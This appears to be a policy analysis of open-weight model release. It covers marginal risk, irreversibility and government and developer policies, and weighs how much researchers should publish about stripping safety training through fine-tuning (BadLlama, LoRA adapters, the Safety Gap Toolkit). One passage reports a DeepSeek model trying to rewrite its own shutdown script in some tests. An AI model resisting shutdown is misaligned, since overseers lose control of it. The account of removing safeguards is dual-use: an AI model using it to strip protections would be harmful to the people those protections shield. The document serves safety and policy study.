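Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that decisions about openness should be based on marginal risk. To assess it, they propose identifying a specific threat, establishing the existing risk and defences, and then looking for evidence that open models increase the risk. The analyst should also ask how easily people could defend against the added risk and state the assumptions behind the answer. They applied this method to earlier studies of misuse and found that most of the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk. For example, a study might show that a model gives instructions for a crime without checking whether a search engine gives them too.

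The October 2023 results do not make a strong case against releasing Llama 2 in particular. Meta had also released the base model, which had no safety training to strip, and other developers had already put WizardLM-uncensored online, so the additional risk from someone repeating the BadLlama experiment was small. A developer that cares about refusals has to consider the base model too, since publishing it makes available much of what the safety training was meant to withhold.

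The objection gets weaker as models improve. A release that copies existing capabilities adds little risk, but one that makes a new capability widely available can add a lot. Small increases also add up. If each new release were 5% more capable than the best model already available, ten releases would raise capability by 63%, though every developer could truthfully call its own contribution minor. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

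Others reply that closed models have the same weakness. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) points out that Qi and colleagues also stripped safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, and concludes that restricting open weights leaves the underlying vulnerability in place. Henderson, Qi and colleagues presented the finding to policymakers in a January 2024 brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and warned that no available measure could guarantee against harmful fine-tuning of open or closed models.

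Keeping weights private does not guarantee safety, but a company that runs the fine-tuning itself has options that disappear once the weights are public. It can screen the training data and reject a suspicious job, or add safety examples, which limited the damage in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. Afterwards it can monitor how customers use the model, close their accounts or stop offering fine-tuning. Successful attacks on closed models in 2023 and 2025 showed that companies don't always use these options well. A fine-tuning API with poor controls gives an attacker nearly everything that open weights would until the company notices the misuse.

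Gomes also argues that restriction may drive people towards unsupervised channels. The evidence includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but they don't involve people who were denied a model's weights, so the size of the effect for open-weight models is a guess. Gomes's argument about the harm to legitimate users seems stronger. Many countries lack the computing power to train their own models and depend on open weights to adapt AI to local needs. A rule against release would restrict all of those users in order to stop a small number of criminals.

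Releasing weights also has safety benefits. Tse and colleagues list independent audits, research that needs direct access to a model's internals, and defensive work on private networks. A decision about release should weigh these benefits against the marginal risk, and some of them would be lost if outsiders could use the model only through an API.

### What irreversibility changes

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it could not delete copies already downloaded or make anyone install a correction.

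The developer's risk assessment is therefore a judgement about the future as well as the present. Fine-tuning methods get cheaper, as Volkov found with Llama 3, and people attach new tools to old models. A test before release estimates what attackers could do with the methods available at the time, but they may be able to do more later.

On the other hand, released weights contribute less to the total risk if a newer model can do more, even though they remain as dangerous as they were. Permanence also matters to some users, such as hospitals or laboratories that run their own copy so that a supplier cannot withdraw it.

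A company cannot take back weights once it has published them, but this is mainly a reason to publish them later, not to withhold them permanently. The company can first test the model with a limited group and learn about problems while it can still correct them. Z.AI took this approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners examined the model first, wider access and an API followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. This delays the benefits, but for most users a delay is a much smaller loss than never getting the weights.

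### What governments and developers have done

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October 2023, listed the removal of safeguards as one of the security risks of publishing weights. It also classified models as "dual-use" by their dangerous capabilities, even if developers had added safeguards against the use of those capabilities. The order required the Commerce Department to consult and report on the risks and benefits of publishing weights, but did not restrict their release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

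The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against indicators of risk and be ready to act. This position was close to that of Kapoor and colleagues. The agency did not specify what level of marginal risk would justify restricting a model.

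The European Union puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its code of practice calls for evaluations, adversarial testing and incident reports, including for openly licensed models that pose systemic risk. Someone who modifies a model can also become responsible for it, but only if the modification is significant. Gomes observes that stripping safety training takes so little computation that it would fall below the threshold for a significant modification. The rules therefore give regulators more influence over the original developer than over the person who removes the safeguards.

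In late 2026, several Chinese developers began to treat dangerous capabilities as a reason to change what they release. Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November after limiting its cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Moonshot similarly removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. The company said it did not want to extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights.

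AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports the results of Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%, so the restricted model failed twice as often. It still outperformed its predecessor. The filtering slowed the growth of offensive ability but did not stop it, as one would expect if hacking draws heavily on general programming skill. Moonshot tested the model as it had trained it, so the results do not show how much of the difference would remain after someone fine-tuned the model on hacking material.

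DeepSeek published a more general policy on 3 December 2026. Under it, the company approves a model's online service and the release of its weights separately, and sorts models into three tiers by comparing them with those already available. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes assessments in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model gets a separate tier in each area, so it might be unremarkable in biology but at the frontier in cyberattacks.

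| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further analysis, mitigation and approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference model | Documented evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

DeepSeek's AI risk management policy requires an internal ethics committee to approve the release of weights in the two higher tiers, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The policy disappeared from DeepSeek's website the day after publication, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026) in the Chinese news outlet Guancha.

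The lowest tier applies the idea of marginal risk, since DeepSeek sees no need for special precautions if people can already download a stronger model. It has the same weakness with successive releases, because the baseline for comparison changes whenever any company publishes a better model. The red lines in the higher tiers partly correct for this because they refer to unacceptable outcomes rather than to competitors.

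DeepSeek also requires candidates for open release to be tested without the safeguards of its online service. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's guardrails and 40% without them. But switching off the service's safeguards leaves the safety training in the weights intact, and anyone who downloads the model can remove that too. Tse and colleagues recommend a stricter test, in which developers fine-tune the model as an adversary would and measure the most dangerous capabilities they can obtain.

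## How much to publish about removing safeguards

Researchers who strip a model's safety training to prove that it can be done end up with a stripped model and a method for making more. The 2023 teams shared different parts of the model and method, and later teams have made still other choices about what to share.

### What the teams released

| Work | Made public | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Gade and colleagues, 2023 | Results, cost, sample answers | Weights, training data, training method |
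| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Results, cost, general technique; benchmark on request | Weights, training data, exact method |
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | Training and evaluation code, results on public prompts, the ten obedience examples | Their own test prompts, nearly all of the models' answers |
| Volkov, 2024 | Names and equations of three standard methods | Training data |

Lermen and colleagues considered two risks, which they called direct misuse (someone obtains their model and uses it) and misuse via replication (someone follows their description to build another). They addressed direct misuse by keeping the weights private and secure. To reduce the risk of replication, they left out the dataset and the exact method, but they named LoRA, so an experienced reader would know roughly where to start.

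Qi and colleagues released their code, reasoning that it would hardly make the attack more accessible because ordinary fine-tuning already weakens refusals. They withheld their test prompts because small changes in wording had led models stripped of safety training to supply what looked like real links to malicious websites. They repeated the tests on AdvBench, whose prompts were already public and less practical, so that others could still check the results.

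Qi and colleagues also told OpenAI about their attack before they published. OpenAI could change its fine-tuning service for every customer at once, and they accepted that such a change might make the attack impossible to reproduce. A similar warning to Meta would have achieved much less, because Meta could not recall Llama 2.

Volkov described the training datasets as proprietary but planned to publish reproducible evaluations. To test the method that removes the refusal direction, Volkov used modified weights that the method's inventors had supplied privately. Researchers can therefore share a model without its safeguards with colleagues they know, without putting it online.

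Dombrowski and colleagues went much further in the *Safety Gap Toolkit*, publishing working code for removing safeguards, along with 51 harmful requests and answers to train on. They also released 1,111 test questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, but without answers, to avoid information hazards (harms from spreading true information). This isn't entirely consistent, since the training set also contains harmful answers, but a correct answer key to the test questions would presumably be far more dangerous.

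OpenAI did not release the versions of gpt-oss that it had fine-tuned for misuse, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), but it published an account of the tests, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. It also asked the nonprofit evaluator METR to review its methods and results. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, limited by OpenAI to those it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. This kind of outside review provides some scrutiny without giving the public a dangerous model.

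Withholding these versions did not stop anyone from altering the public weights. VentureBeat reported that a researcher had turned the smaller gpt-oss-20b into a base model with weaker alignment.

### The bare finding

When Lermen and colleagues announced their results on an online forum, some readers thought they had already said too much. One had found the same thing and kept quiet, believing that nobody should draw attention to a safety problem without offering a solution. Another belonged to a team that planned to take such results privately to politicians. One of the researchers replied that they had asked many people whether publishing would increase the danger, and that someone had to show that LoRA fine-tuning could remove safety training.

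The researchers had the stronger argument. No known safeguard survives enough fine-tuning, so a rule against publishing problems without solutions would still prevent publication of the finding in late 2026. It would also keep many people who might work on the problem from learning about it. Private briefings reach fewer people, and with only those, politicians would have to act on a claim that outside experts had no chance to dispute.

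A would-be misuser learns from the finding alone that the attack works and is cheap. In their announcement, the researchers acknowledged that they might inspire imitators. But fine-tuning was a standard technique, and three people in the discussion said they had seen the same effect in their own work. Gade had expected the attack to succeed to some degree and was unsure only what resources it would take. Gade thought the cost was the useful part for people making decisions about models. Legislators probably can't discover the cost by trying the attack themselves, as someone planning to misuse a model can.

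Other readers doubted that the finding mattered much. One argued that fine-tuning achieved no more than the old trick of making a reply begin with "Sure!", and that models only repeated what people could find online. Another asked why a criminal would fine-tune a model when a plausible cover story might get the same help from an ordinary chatbot. One of the researchers answered that it would be hard to invent a cover story for a request like help making anthrax.

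If the doubters were right, the finding was less important and publishing it was less dangerous. They had a reasonable point about Llama 2, since a simple prompt change had already removed many of its refusals. The point is weaker for later models that contain more knowledge and have safeguards that are harder to bypass with prompts.

### Training code and data

Code for removing refusals is mostly ordinary fine-tuning code, which is freely available because businesses use it to adapt models. A published attack saves users from having to find settings that work and fix whatever breaks. The *Safety Gap Toolkit* automates the search for settings. Saving them this work matters because many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

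Using the toolkit still takes some expertise. Dombrowski and colleagues had to write a separate program to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.1 405B because the toolkit could not do it on their eight GPUs. The toolkit's users are therefore likely to be people who could have built something similar, though more slowly.

Defenders gain more from code, because the details of an attack can decide the outcome of a test. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes in training settings defeated safeguards designed to resist tampering. A developer who tests a defence against a poorly tuned attack may wrongly conclude that the defence works. Shared code lets every developer at least start from an attack known to succeed against ordinary safety training.

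*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* compares its toolkit to AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image-recognition systems, which it credits with encouraging better defences. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the toolkit seem less open to misuse than it is. Code that removes safeguards produces a model that some people would like to use, while most people gain nothing they want from fooling an image classifier in a laboratory.

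Readers also need the method to check a claim about cost. Gade and colleagues reported what BadLlama had cost, but nobody could repeat the run without the data or the training method. Volkov's later result was not fully independent, because Volkov used their data and worked at Palisade Research, as did three of the four BadLlama researchers. The 2026 tests by Hossain and colleagues are better evidence that safeguards are generally easy to remove, but they do not verify the cost reported for BadLlama.

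Even the refusal counts needed checking. In the 2023 announcement of the 70B result, the original Llama 2-Chat was reported to have refused 618 of the 783 RefusalBench prompts, but Lermen and colleagues give 744 in the later version of their paper. The correction makes the effect of fine-tuning look larger and does not threaten the conclusion. The original model was already public, so the benchmark was all an outsider lacked to investigate the difference. Offering it on request was a sensible compromise, although it let the researchers decide who could check their work. One reader asked them to release it because AdvBench, another benchmark, was so limited.

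Training data is harder to judge than code. Withholding it does little to stop people from removing refusals, since ten examples can be enough and anyone can write that many. But a large collection of detailed harmful answers may be dangerous even if no one trains a model on it.

Keeping such answers secret also makes a stripped model's danger harder to measure. The most direct test would be to give the model realistic harmful requests and compare its answers with ones written by experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such benchmark and thought that publishing one could be a serious security risk. They instead multiplied a model's accuracy on mostly harmless multiple-choice questions by the share of harmful requests it complied with. This product overstates the risk if a model knows the general science but is worse at the dangerous parts. They suggest that other researchers could build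 private test sets and run them with the public code. This seems the best available arrangement, although outsiders would have to take some results on trust.

### Stripped weights and adapters

Releasing weights with the safety training removed helps a misuser most, because the misuser no longer needs training data, working code or any knowledge of fine-tuning. With LoRA and similar methods, the whole modification fits in an adapter file. Volkov puts its size at under 100 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight. Once the file is online, the researcher cannot take it back.

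Defenders have some use for stripped weights too. In the forum discussion, a reader suggested comparing the adapter's activity on prompts the original model would refuse with its activity on harmless ones, and one of the researchers offered the reader access. A shared set of stripped models would also help developers compare repair methods, which is hard when each method starts from a different model.

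*SafeTune* (2026), which describes a library for detecting and repairing lost safety training, gives that reason. The project is releasing its weakened LoRA adapters in stages but is not releasing harmful training data or prompts. Models with these adapters refuse less often than the originals, and researchers can test a repair method on a partly weakened model without anyone publishing the most compliant version they can make. *SafeTune* also acknowledges that people could reverse the repair techniques to weaken safety on purpose.

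*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) releases its code and configurations but keeps its adapters private, even though the fine-tuning was meant to make models less likely to leak passwords. Under the checklist attached to the paper, models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards, such as usage guidelines, restricted access or filters. Only restricted access would do much to prevent misuse of an open-weight model stripped of its safety training, since a user can ignore the guidelines and switch off the filter.

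The main argument for publishing stripped weights anyway is that similar models are already available. Gade and colleagues listed guardrail-free versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon that other developers had released by 2023. Casper and colleagues write that people have since fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Another stripped copy of an old model therefore adds almost nothing to what people can already get.

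Publishing a stripped version of a new and more capable model can help misusers, at least for a while. Volkov reports that a high-quality stripped version of Llama 3 70B appeared 20 days after the original. A researcher who had published one on release day would have given misusers a head start of up to three weeks. The head start might be longer for the largest models, since fewer people have the hardware to fine-tune them.

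Publicly releasing stripped weights saves misusers three weeks, a modest gain, but it does little for defenders, who can make their own stripped model from published code for a few dollars or obtain one privately, as Volkov did. There is therefore a good case for withholding stripped weights even when the delay is short. Withholding ordinary fine-tuning code, however, slows defenders and has little benefit.

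### Whether withholding delayed anyone

Secrecy in 2023 probably did not keep the basic ability to remove safeguards from anyone determined to have it. Yang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues had already published their attacks when Gade and colleagues wrote up BadLlama, which cites both. Others had also released versions of Llama 2 without guardrails, including one with 70 billion parameters.

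Withholding BadLlama may still have slightly reduced the quality of the uncensored models people could get. BadLlama gave more helpful answers to harmful requests than WizardLM-uncensored, the best-ranked public alternative of its size, so some people may have had to use a worse model. It is impossible to say how long that lasted or whether it prevented any harm, because people who try to remove a model's safeguards and give up leave no public record, and neither do those who succeed and keep the result to themselves.

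The 20 days it took for a stripped version of Llama 3 to appear cannot settle the question either, because the 2023 papers had already drawn attention to the problem by April 2024. That version might have appeared later if the papers had never been published, or sooner if everything had been released with them. The harm from secrecy is just as uncertain, since nobody knows whether an open RefusalBench or a public BadLlama would have led to a better defence.

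Developers of open-weight models disclose less than most of these researchers do. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025 and found reports of harmful modification tests for only one, gpt-oss. They caution that other developers may have run such tests without mentioning them. They also report that some major open-model developers do not consistently offer legal protection to people who test safeguards in good faith, and that some impose legal terms or technical obstacles against such tests.

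They propose that openness should extend to research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. They do not discuss attack code, and their proposal does not require a developer to publish a model stripped of its safeguards. A developer can report how far refusals fell after adversarial fine-tuning and how capable the resulting model was, as OpenAI did, and keep that model private. An attacker can learn much of this by fine-tuning the public weights for a few dollars, so omitting these results from the documentation mostly keeps them from everyone else.
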